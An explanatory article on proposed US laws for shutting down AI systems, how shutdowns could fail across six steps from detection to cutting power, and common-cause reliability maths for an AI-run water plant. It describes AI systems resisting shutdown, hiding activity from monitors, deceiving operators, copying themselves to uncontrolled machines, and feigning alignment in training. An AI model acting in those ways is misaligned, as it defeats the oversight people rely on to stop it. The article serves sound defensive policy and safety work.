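The department could order a company to use these abilities after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence could also order a shutdown. However, the draft only requires the homeland security secretary to consult them. The company would carry out the order itself. The government would get no direct access to developers' servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

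An incident counts if a system's unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Other triggers require no harm, such as a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure is one of the listed examples. Events during structured testing do not count.

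These triggers fit wrong actions better than the other failure modes. A lending model that slowly gets worse would have to cause $100 million of damage before the department could act. A model that works as intended but worries officials, like the two that the government withdrew through export controls in June, would probably not qualify. The bill would therefore add another power to stop AI, but it would not replace the use of export controls.

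A company that disobeyed an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest covered company earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI, so it could not afford to refuse for long. A company that earns $50 billion a year could afford the maximum fine for some time, because it is about 15% of daily revenue. The department could also ask the attorney general to take a company to court.

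The draft excuses a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse an off switch that fails in an emergency, though the flaw would be easy to correct. The draft does not require companies to test the switch beforehand, although the department would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards, which could include tests. Owners of American chemical plants are already legally required to test their emergency shutdown systems.

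### What the bill would do for dependent services

The draft mentions dependent services in two places. When writing its rule, the department must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. It must also consider requiring a graduated response, in which a company might slow the model, disable one of its capabilities or move dependent operations to "a backup system or an earlier version" before a shutdown.

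These are good ideas, but the department would only have to consider them. The section on emergency orders requires an order to be proportionate to the incident, but does not require the department to consider the effect on customers. A developer can provide only part of a backup, because it can keep an earlier version of the model running but cannot send somebody to work the valves at a waterworks.

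The developer would have to tell customers about an order, and how much it might affect them, as soon as practicable. The draft bill sets no date on which an order expires and no test that a system must pass before it returns. The developer has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department then has five days to answer. The order stays in force during this time, so even a successful appeal could take a week to lift it. If the department does not answer, the appeal fails, and the developer can go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives customers no right of appeal.

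An operator of an essential service should therefore have a fallback that lasts much longer than a week. The June 2026 order kept a working model off for more than two weeks. A developer could easily need longer to find out why its system had disobeyed instructions.

### Two bills without a government shutdown order

The Stop Rogue AI Act deals with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) operating inside an organisation's own network. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says that most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have or what those agents can reach. The bill would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding agents, verifying who built and operates them, monitoring them and revoking their access. *New bill cracks down on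 AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) adds that the standards would cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do.

Federal agencies and their contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The standards would be guidance for everyone else. Several companies supporting the bill sell network security or internet services and could profit from it, but operators still need a way to find agents, because they cannot switch off ones they do not know about.

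Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require any company selling an advanced AI model in the United States to install a kill switch. The company, not the government, would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, blocked it by objecting.

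| Bill | Who could order a stop | Against whom | Trigger | Dependent services | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland security secretary, through CISA | Developers of the largest commercial models | A covered incident, such as ten deaths or interference with a shutdown | The department must consider backups and the risk to infrastructure | Introduced 23 July; sponsor urging passage on 6 August |
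| Stop Rogue AI Act | Each organisation, for agents on its own network | Individual agents | Left to the organisation, guided by NIST's standards | None in the sponsor's summary | Introduced 9 September |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company selling the model | Its own model | Kennedy spoke of an AI that becomes uncontrollable | None reported | Fast-track request blocked 16 September |

Lieu told CNBC in August that the House bill had to pass this year (Office of Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The outlook in the Senate was poor even before Paul's objection, as neither Kennedy's bill nor two other AI bills there had a timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

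### Six steps from detection to cutting the power

A legal power to order a shutdown is useful only if someone can carry out the order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab on 28 October, examines what American authorities could do about an AI system that its operators no longer control. It arranges the possible responses as a ladder of six steps.

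| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect the system voluntarily or revoke its credentials | The developer or cloud provider | The system has credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
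| 4. Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses, is compromised or cannot be reached; a court order takes time |
| 5. Force others to disconnect the network | Internet carriers and exchanges, and the data centre's operator | There are many companies to reach, one missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut the electricity | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

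Cutting the power comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise response. Authorities would need it only if the earlier steps had failed. That could happen because the developer was unwilling or unable to act, because the system had compromised the tools for stopping it, or because nobody could agree quickly enough that control had been lost. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable system could cause all of them by deceiving the people in charge, so treating these failures as independent would be a mistake.

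In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, trains it further for its cybersecurity work, and runs it on rented space in a shared data centre. The system begins breaking into other organisations, including utilities and hospitals, while the firm's monitoring shows nothing unusual. The original developer cannot stop it, because the licence gives the developer no control over the modified system or the machines running it.

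The AI Kill Switch Act might not help in this case. A mid-sized firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the system, so the department could not send it an order. The original developer would be covered but could not carry out an order. The draft lets the department change its definitions by rule, taking into account how developers make their models available. It would be sensible to add firms that run licensed copies.

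### Why electricity makes a poor off switch

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the power to a dangerous AI system today. If the private companies involved did not act voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts, with cutting power through the grid as a weak fallback. In an obvious emergency threatening the whole country, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The law matters more for a moderately dangerous system, because officials would probably wait for clear authority before acting.

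Enforcing a shutdown also requires finding the machines that run the system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train one. A utility knows how much electricity a building uses, but not which programs are running inside.

Backup power can keep a data centre running after the utility disconnects it. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own supply. If a data centre with ten minutes of battery power and 48 hours of generator fuel is disconnected at noon on Friday, it can run until Sunday. The batteries carry the load until the generators start. Officials could send someone in to stop the generators, but anyone who can reach them can usually switch off the right machines instead.

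Cutting a data centre's power to stop one tenant's AI also affects others. If the data centre has 200 tenants, the other 199 may lose their servers when the backup generators run out of fuel, and one of them might run a clinic's booking system. Unless the data centre has its own power line, the utility may also cut off nearby homes, which have no generators and would lose power immediately.

Two protections recommended for other failures make a dangerous AI system harder to stop. A backup generator at a data centre keeps a grid operator's AI tools available during a blackout, but it would also keep a dangerous system running. A hospital or telephone company that stores a model on its own machines can keep using it if the supplier withdraws it, but the supplier cannot stop that copy in an emergency. An operator that keeps its own copy therefore needs its own way to stop it, such as a labelled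 switch for the machines that run it, and somebody on duty who is allowed to use the switch.

Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system rather than how to stop it. This is slightly unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to maintain a working shutdown and would have officials verify that they had obeyed an order. The criticism seems right for the last three steps, which involve data centres, network companies and utilities. The paper covers only American authorities and excludes systems that could move to other computers faster than officials could find them. Cutting the power would probably not stop those systems.

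### Stopping one account, one network or one use

Most incidents should need much less than a general shutdown. Suppose a supplier answers 10 million requests an hour from 20,000 organisations, and one customer's agent begins attacking other companies with 500 requests an hour. Shutting down the model would stop the attack but also interrupt every other customer's work. Revoking the agent's credential, the digital key that lets it use the service, would affect only that customer.

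The narrow stop works only if the supplier finds every credential that the agent can use. If there are 20, and the supplier has a 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is only about 36%. A general shutdown does not depend on this search because it stops every request to the model. An inventory of agents, like the one the Stop Rogue AI Act would encourage, makes the supplier more likely to find every credential. If it raised the chance of finding each one to 99.5%, the chance of finding all 20 would be about 90%.

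Isolating a network is often the best choice for a plant or utility, because the operator can do it alone. A waterworks can unplug the connection between an AI system and the pumps without asking the supplier or the government, and without knowing what has gone wrong. The AI may keep doing harm elsewhere, but it can no longer control the pumps. The operator should know beforehand what else uses that connection, because it may also carry the alarms.

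A supplier can also suspend one use of a model. For example, it might stop the model running commands on other computers but still let it answer questions. A hospital that uses the model to summarise notes would be unaffected, while a company whose agent adjusts equipment would have to switch to manual control. The supplier has to build in a way to suspend uses separately beforehand, or it may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did in June.

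A supplier could begin with the narrowest stop that might work and set a deadline for widening it. For instance, if the attacks continued 15 minutes after it revoked the known credentials, it would suspend the model's ability to run commands. If they continued for another 30 minutes, it would shut the model down. Setting these times beforehand avoids an argument during the incident. Starting narrow would be wrong if the fault were in the model itself and appeared at many customers at once, because revoking accounts one by one would leave most copies running.

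### Who inside the company can stop the system

Someone at the developer still has to carry out an emergency order. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) searched the public record for who that would be. They applied three methods from industries such as aviation and chemicals to an imaginary AI company whose own staff use an AI agent to write code. The first method uses published safety documents to identify who is supposed to do what. The second examines how a control, such as an instruction to pause, could come too late or not at all. The third examines how ordinary variations in daily work gradually weaken safeguards.

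The published documents described many technical controls but were much vaguer about who was responsible. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as having the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an AI system. They found that someone was authorised to expand a system's deployment temporarily before an audit, but found nobody with matching authority to reduce it.

The researchers acknowledge that companies may have people authorized to order a shutdown without saying so. They built their example from public materials, and other analysts might have drawn the system differently. Still, customers and regulators cannot rely on an arrangement they cannot see. The draft AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to be able to shut down its model, but not to name who may give the order outside working hours. Requiring companies to name one person and two deputies would cost almost nothing.

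Delay is another problem. The team identified a 30-minute monitoring delay as one of the gaps. An agent that makes one change every ten seconds would make 180 in that time. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would have 15 days to report an incident to the government. A government order therefore cannot replace an automatic trip like the one at a chemical plant. It would be useful mainly when an incident lasted for days or the company refused to act.

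Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control inside a company as no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt changes made through AI in time to prevent serious harm. By that standard, a system can be out of control without resisting shutdown, if so much depends on it that stopping it would do too much harm. An operator should therefore connect something new to an AI system only if the system could still be stopped safely. For example, a hospital should make sure its pharmacy can dispense medicines without a model before relying on that model, because otherwise a shutdown could hurt patients.

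### Whether a sudden stop would do more harm

Critics of shutdown powers worry about the services that depend on AI. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that letting the government order a model shut down raises concerns about whether businesses could keep operating. In the Senate, Paul warned that an open-ended requirement could affect AI throughout the economy, from search engines to medicine. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions.

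A general shutdown would be more dangerous than the loss of one hospital's software, because it would be a deliberate common-cause failure. Every user would lose the model at once, so hospitals and utilities could not count on help from their neighbours.

Attackers could also target the shutdown mechanism itself. By forging an order, or stealing the login of the person who carries it out, they could cut off thousands of organisations without accessing any of their networks. Requiring two people to approve each shutdown would make this harder but add some delay. A government could also misuse the power. The export order of June 2026 gave people reason to worry about this, because officials never published the technical assessment behind it.

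Supporters reply that the alternative is to find out during an emergency whether a company can stop its own system. A supporter quoted by the Office of Ted Lieu notes that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter quoted there argues that developers with good controls will release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. This is a plausible prediction, because a hospital would rather buy a system it can stop. Brad Carson, president of an advocacy group, told Nextgov that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch".

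The best argument for the House bill is that the US government can already force a model off the market. It did so in June, with almost no notice, under a rule written for other purposes. The bill would at least require a defined incident, a proportionate response, notice to users, a report to Congress and a way to appeal. People who fear sudden or arbitrary shutdowns have good reason to want these limits, and to ask that they apply to export orders too.

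Paul's objection applies more strongly to Kennedy's bill than to Lieu and Moran's, whose thresholds would exclude the makers of most prescription software. That software could still stop working if it relied on a covered model. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, but Kennedy rejected this as a further delay. Congress could reasonably require an off switch now and take longer to study the government's power to use it, because a company will need to be able to stop its model whoever decides to shut it down.

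### How a prepared fallback makes a stop usable

Much of the disagreement depends on how well customers can manage without the model. Suppose an AI system is causing $2 million of damage an hour. If its customers have no fallback, switching it off costs them $5 million an hour, so an official who compares the two figures will leave it running and hope the developer finds a narrower solution. If most customers have a manual method or a second model ready, switching it off costs them $500,000 an hour, and the official can order the shutdown at once, which avoids the damage the system would do during a delay.

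The official would need to know this before the incident. The Kill Switch Act places its duties on developers, who usually cannot tell which of their customers' uses are essential or how long those customers could do without them. Banks in the UK and the EU already have to work this out for their own critical services. A similar duty for American hospitals and utilities would fill a large gap in the bill. Each operator could report to CISA which of its services depend on a covered model, how long their fallbacks last and when it last practised using them.

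It would be a mistake to exempt any operators from a shutdown, though some will ask for it. If 300 accounts belonging to hospitals and utilities stayed connected while all the others lost access, those 300 would become the most valuable accounts for an attacker or a misbehaving agent to take over. A short delay is safer. The supplier could warn these customers first and give them 20 minutes to switch to manual work, though a hospital can use that time well only if its staff already know what to do. Alternatively, the supplier could move them to an earlier version of the model if that version doesn't have the same fault.

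## A worked calculation for a water utility

In this hypothetical example, an AI system sets how much chlorine a utility's treatment plant adds to a town's drinking water. The calculation shows how much each of the plant's protections saves and how far it depends on the others. All the numbers are illustrative.

One night the AI begins adding far too much chlorine. A single unit of damage combines harm to customers with cost to the utility. While the dosing is wrong, unsafe water reaches people's taps, and the damage is 100 units an hour. While the plant is shut and the town has no supply, it is 20 units an hour. While staff run the plant by hand, it is 2 units an hour, mostly for overtime and wasted chemicals. The total is therefore:

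100 × hours of wrong dosing + 20 × hours without service + 2 × hours of manual running

Without any protection, the wrong dosing lasts 6 hours, until customer complaints lead an engineer to shut down the plant. The supplier then needs 72 hours to provide a working controller. The damage is 600 units for the dosing and 1,440 for the outage, or 2,040 in all.

### Adding the protections in turn

Suppose the utility installs a device that detects high chlorine and, within 0.1 hours (six minutes), stops the dosing pump and closes the plant's outlet valve. The wrong dosing now causes 10 units of damage instead of 600, and the total falls to 1,450. Most of the damage remains because the town still has no water for three days.

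Next, the utility trains its staff so that they can start running the plant by hand one hour after the stop. The town is without water for 1 hour, a loss of 20 units, and the staff run the plant for the other 71 hours, a loss of 142. With the 10 units for the wrong dosing, the total is 172.

Finally, the utility keeps a replacement controller that its engineers can have working 12 hours after the stop instead of 72. Manual running then lasts 11 hours and costs 22 units, and the total is 52.

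In this order, manual running saves 1,278 units and the replacement saves only 120. The replacement looks like a poor purchase only because it comes last.

| Protections in place | Wrong dosing | No service | Manual running | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 1,440 | 0 | 2,040 |
| Stop | 10 | 1,440 | 0 | 1,450 |
| Manual running | 600 | 20 | 142 | 762 |
| Replacement | 600 | 240 | 0 | 840 |
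| Stop and manual running | 10 | 20 | 142 | 172 |
| Stop and replacement | 10 | 240 | 0 | 250 |
| Manual running and replacement | 600 | 20 | 22 | 642 |
| All three | 10 | 20 | 22 | 52 |

The stop saves 590 units regardless of the utility's other protections, because none of them shortens the period of wrong dosing. Manual running and the replacement both shorten the same outage, so each saves less when the other is in place. If the plant already has a stop, the replacement saves 1,200 units without manual running and 120 with it.

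### When the staff can't hold out

The damage with stop and manual running is 172 units only if staff can work the plant for three days. If they can last only until hour 24, the town loses its water again for the remaining 48 hours, and the damage rises to 1,036. With the replacement it stays at 52, because staff have to last only until hour 12. The replacement then saves 984 units instead of 120, so a manager who overestimates how long staff can last will underestimate the replacement's value.

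Hour 24 is also a deadline for testing the replacement, because each hour that engineers spend testing costs 2 units before then and 20 units afterwards.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the replacement has the same fault as the original, and that 12 hours of testing would be enough to find and correct it. If the engineers test until hour 24, the total is 76 units. If they connect the replacement untested at hour 12 and it has no fault, the total is 52. If it has the fault, it stops the plant again, the staff run the plant until they are exhausted, and the town waits for the supplier's controller at hour 72, which brings the total to about 1,064. The average without testing is therefore about 254 units, far more than the 76 with testing. Testing adds 24 units when the replacement is sound, but if the staff could last only until hour 12, the same tests would add 240, and the engineers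 would be tempted to skip them.

Manual operation may also fail from the start. If it works only half the time, the damage with all three protections is 52 when it works and 250 when it fails, an average of 151. Without the replacement, the average is 811. The one-half figure is an assumption. Studies of doctors working without their usual AI have produced mixed results on how much skill people lose, so a utility would have to get its own figure from drills.

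One event can also defeat two protections. For example, an attacker might disable both the stop and the manual controls. Suppose each fails one time in ten and the replacement always works. The average damage is about 131 units whether the failures are unconnected or always happen together, because in this simple sum each failure adds its own hours of damage regardless of the other. But the chance of the worst night, with 840 units of damage, rises from 1% if the failures are unconnected to 10% if they always happen together, which a utility that looks only at averages would miss.

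### Three devices and the beta factor

With the other two protections working, a stop that fails one time in ten raises the average damage from 52 units to 111, because each failure adds 590 units. The utility therefore installs three stopping devices, any one of which can shut down the plant.

*Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a guide prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines two events as independent if the chance of both happening is the product of their separate chances. If the three devices are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 demands (occasions when the plant needs them), and the average damage is 52.6 units.

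But the three devices may share causes of failure. A technician may calibrate them all on the same morning with the same wrong solution, so each reads low. They may also draw their samples through one pipe, which can clog. Rausand's university lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, distinguish the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why several did. In the calibration example, the root cause is the wrong solution and the coupling factor is the shared technician and procedure. Rausand also lists shared design, software, location and environment as coupling factors.

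The beta-factor model allows for such failures with a single extra number. The first volume of the NRC guide, from 1988, describes it as the most widely used model of its type and the first applied to common causes in practical risk studies. K. N. Fleming, who co-wrote the guide, published *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* in 1974.

For three devices, any one of which is enough, the chance that all fail is:

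((1 − b) × q)³ + b × q

Here q is the chance that a single device fails when the plant needs it, and b, which engineers usually write as β, is the share of a device's failures that come from a cause affecting all three devices. Both are 0.1 in this example.

The chance that a shared cause disables all three devices is b × q, or 0.01. Each device also has a (1 − b) × q, or 0.09, chance of failing for its own reasons, so the chance that all three do so at once is 0.09³, or 0.000729. Adding 0.01 and 0.000729 gives about 0.0107, or roughly one failure in 93 demands. This is almost eleven times worse than once in 1,000, and shared causes account for nearly all of the failures.

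Adding devices does little about this. The chance of total failure is 1.8% with two devices, 1.07% with three and 1.01% with four, and it stays above 1% however many are added. Halving the shared failures, from a tenth to a twentieth, reduces it to about 0.6% with only three devices.

The result also depends on how the utility connects the devices. The NRC guide gives the example of a system that needs two of its three components. Requiring two of the three chlorine devices to signal a stop before the plant shuts down prevents many needless shutdowns, but the protection fails if any two devices fail. The formula becomes 3 × ((1 − b) × q)² + b × q, which gives about 3.4%.

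### How far to trust the formula

The guide suggests 0.1 (10%) as a cautious value of b for a first estimate. Rausand describes a checklist of about 40 questions in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, which gives a value between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that act on their signals. At 1%, the utility's three devices would fail together about once in 500 demands, only twice as often as if they were independent. The questions cover separation, training and the maturity of the design, among other things, so the value is partly a judgement.

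The model also assumes that a shared cause always disables every device. Records from nuclear plants show that a shared cause often leaves some devices working, but the NRC guide finds the model's results reasonably accurate for up to three or four devices. With more devices, the model tends to overestimate the danger.

Rausand also criticizes how people use the formula. If engineers remove some shared failures and lower b without changing q, the formula counts the removed failures as each device's own. In the example, halving b raises the calculated figure for each device's own failures from 9% to 9.5%, although the devices have improved. The effect on the total is tiny here, but the analyst should lower q as well.

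These weaknesses matter less than ignoring shared failures altogether. In a lecture on nuclear risk assessment, Zio (2025) warns that leaving out shared failures leads to "gross underestimation of risk". One of his examples is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama.

At the invented utility, however, shared failures among the three devices raise the average damage only from 52.6 units to 58. Making manual running reliable, when it had worked only half the time, prevents 99 units of damage, so after installing three devices, the utility should spend its next money on training staff. This changes if the harm is much worse. If the chlorine could kill people and wrong dosing counted as 10,000 units an hour, failures of the stop would add an average of about 59 units with independent devices and 633 with shared failures.

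### Identical backup controllers

A utility might also add redundancy by running three copies of the AI model on three servers. This protects well against a broken server but does almost nothing to prevent a wrong answer, because identical copies given the same readings will normally calculate the same dose.

Suppose a controller fails one time in ten on nights when a storm muddies the river, and that nine-tenths of those failures come from the model and one-tenth from the server. With q at 0.1 and b at 0.9, the chance that all three copies fail is just over 9%, compared with 10% for a single copy, so the extra servers barely reduce the risk. Adding voting among the copies makes the result worse in one respect, because an operator who sees the same dose from three controllers will be less inclined to question it.

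Shared faults in ordinary software cause the same problem. *Hazard analysis for identifying common cause failures of digital safety systems* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang) describes it as difficult to address.

A different kind of controller can be a better backup than a second copy of the AI, even if it makes more errors. Suppose the utility checks the AI's chlorine dose against a conventional program that sets the dose in proportion to water flow. On stormy nights, the program is wrong 20% of the time and the AI 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 2% of stormy nights. If the backup is a second copy of the AI, both are wrong on about 9%. When the two controllers disagree, an operator knows that something needs checking, though not which one is right.

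The errors may be related. If both controllers use the same flow meter, a faulty meter will give both wrong readings. In the NRC guide's example, analysts should not treat pumps that are identical except for their motors as fully independent. The same applies to two AI products built on one model.

### Shared weaknesses in AI safety methods

Even separately built models may share weaknesses if their makers trained them in similar ways. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether the methods developers use to make AI behave as intended are separate layers of protection. As with the chlorine devices, extra methods add little protection if they all fail together.

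Dung and Mai compare seven methods with seven conditions under which a method might fail. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Another method has an AI do the rating, and a third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. All three require few enough resources to fit into current training, but in the comparison they share five of the seven failure conditions. Two of these are that a model may behave well in training but differently in new situations, and that it may only pretend to share its developers' aims.

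Some pairs of techniques, such as debate and representation engineering, share far fewer weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. The only weakness Dung and Mai find that clearly affects both is unsafe behaviour in situations unlike those in training. Whether debate works in practice is still an open question, so the pair remains a research subject that a utility cannot order.

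Dung and Mai's comparison is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. They count a weakness if it gives a method a "non-negligible chance" of failing, so two methods that share a weakness may not fail at the same time, and b can't be calculated from their table. They also study catastrophic harm from very capable AI, not chlorine in a water supply. But their warning still applies to the utility's suppliers, because a second company's assurance that it trained its model safely is weaker evidence if it used the same methods as the first.

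The arithmetic supports their recommendation that research should often favor a less reliable method that fails for different reasons over a more reliable one that fails together with the rest. The same reasoning supports keeping the old dosing program. They also suggest holding some methods in reserve in case conditions change, much as the utility holds a replacement controller.

### Perrow and Sagan on the cost of redundancy

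In the calculation so far, extra devices have at worst been useless, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that they can do harm. According to his theory of "normal accidents", some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and where trouble spreads quickly between them. Every added safety device is another part that can interact with the others.

Suppose the utility connects its three chlorine devices through a new box that compares their readings and shuts down the plant if any of them detects a problem. If the box itself fails 2% of the time, the chance that the plant will fail to stop is about 3%, which is higher than the 1.8% for two devices wired directly to the pump.

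Perrow's argument is somewhat stronger for AI systems. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of the hidden flaws that developers build into AI through shortcuts and poor design. According to the paper, many of these flaws stay dormant and spread through tightly connected chains of data and models. A second AI controller that takes its data from the same chain would add complexity and still be exposed to such a flaw.

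Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, is more concerned with people. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he questioned the rush to hire more guards for American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The guards might all fail for the same reason, for instance if one of them was working with the attackers. They might also do less because they relied on one another, which he called social shirking. He also described overcompensation, in which managers who feel better protected take greater risks.

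Overcompensation could cancel the benefit of the utility's new devices. At one dosing fault a year, the utility can expect 0.1 unstopped faults a year with one device and about 0.0107 with three. But if the managers then give the AI more freedom and faults rise to ten a year, the expected number rises to 0.107, slightly more than it was with one device.

Sagan describes a real case of shirking in *On the Brink*, published in The American Scholar. In August 2007, six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads were mistakenly loaded under the wings of a B-52 bomber, which flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana. Nobody checked what kind of missiles they were because everyone assumed somebody else would. The aircraft spent more than 24 hours on runways without the special guards for nuclear weapons, and the pilots did not know what they were carrying. Sagan writes that each additional precaution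 makes a system more complex and encourages "a false sense of confidence".

### How strong the shirking effect is

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's warning was useful but that his result depended on the numbers he chose. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn also used 15%, but as a relative reduction, so each extra guard multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85.

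The same calculation applies to people who check the AI's doses before the plant uses them. The table gives the chance that at least one checker catches a wrong dose.

| Checkers | Nobody relaxes | Each extra checker costs the others 15 points | Each extra checker leaves the others with 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% |
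| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 0% | 91% |

A second checker helps in every column. By the sixth checker, performance has collapsed in Sagan's version and stopped improving in Bunn's. Bunn thinks the multiplier is more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently do not believe that guards become useless after the first few. This is reasonable, though managers who had never tested their guards could be wrong. Bunn also notes that there were no public data on how strong the effect was.

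Bunn adds that larger groups can do things that small ones cannot, such as having two people present for every critical task. But he also gives further reasons why hurried expansion can fail, such as longer hours for the existing guards. A utility would have the same problem if it ran its plant by hand for three days with one exhausted shift.

Other specialists disagreed about how much the theory explains. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to protecting nuclear sites, and preferred to start from the risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs among real guards or operators.

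The evidence supports the utility having a second checker, but only if the two checkers work separately. Each could write down an acceptable dose before seeing the other's figure or the AI's. Training another person to run the plant is probably worth more than adding a third or fourth checker.

### Different, separate, simple and tested

Engineers respond to Perrow and Sagan by trying to improve their existing devices rather than add more. They try to make the devices simpler and less alike, keep them apart, and test them in ways that reveal shared faults.

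Diversity means using devices that work in different ways. The NRC guide tells analysts to always treat identical redundant components as a group that can fail together. For diverse components, it describes independence as a good assumption based on operating experience, unless they contain identical parts. The utility could keep one chlorine sensor and replace another with a meter that measures how much chemical leaves the store. A faulty batch of chlorine sensors would then not affect the meter. The utility would need a second kind of spare part and a second maintenance procedure, which would add slightly to the complexity that worried Perrow.

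Separation protects against a fire, a flood or an intruder who reaches one room. The guide recommends visiting the plant to check that the separation is real. Moisture spreading through cable pipes has caused several component failures, and unsealed pipes could carry it between rooms that look separate. The utility's devices also need separate wiring and sample pipes, and they must not share a login that would let someone switch them all off.

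Simple protections are the best reply to Perrow, because some of them add hardly any new interactions. Suppose the plant normally uses 60 litres of chlorine solution a day, and the utility feeds the dosing pump from an 80-litre tank that staff refill by hand, rather than from a large store. If the AI runs the pump at ten times the normal rate, the tank is empty after 3.2 hours, and a float switch then closes the outlet valve so that no untreated water leaves the plant. This is a slow way to stop the dosing, but a software fault cannot increase the tank's capacity. If every other stopping device has failed, the tank reduces the loss from wrong dosing from 600 units to 320.

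Testing can prevent shared faults as well as find them. The guide describes three pumps that need the same maintenance. If staff service one pump each month and test it a month later, they will probably discover a mistake made on the first pump before they repeat it on the third. The utility could stagger the calibration of its three chlorine devices in the same way and use different technicians. If it calibrated all three on one morning, which is more convenient, one bad bottle of solution could disable them all until the next test.

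If a device works in 29 tests out of 29, the utility can be about 95% confident that it fails less than one time in ten. But to be equally confident that all three devices fail together less than once in 1,000 demands, the utility would need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure, which would take 250 years at one test a month. A supplier that promises such a figure must therefore be relying on an argument that the devices are independent. The utility can check this argument by looking for what the devices share and testing what happens when a shared part fails. For example, it can block a sample pipe or disconnect a sensor during a quiet hour, with staff ready to shut the plant down by hand, and see how many of the devices still work.
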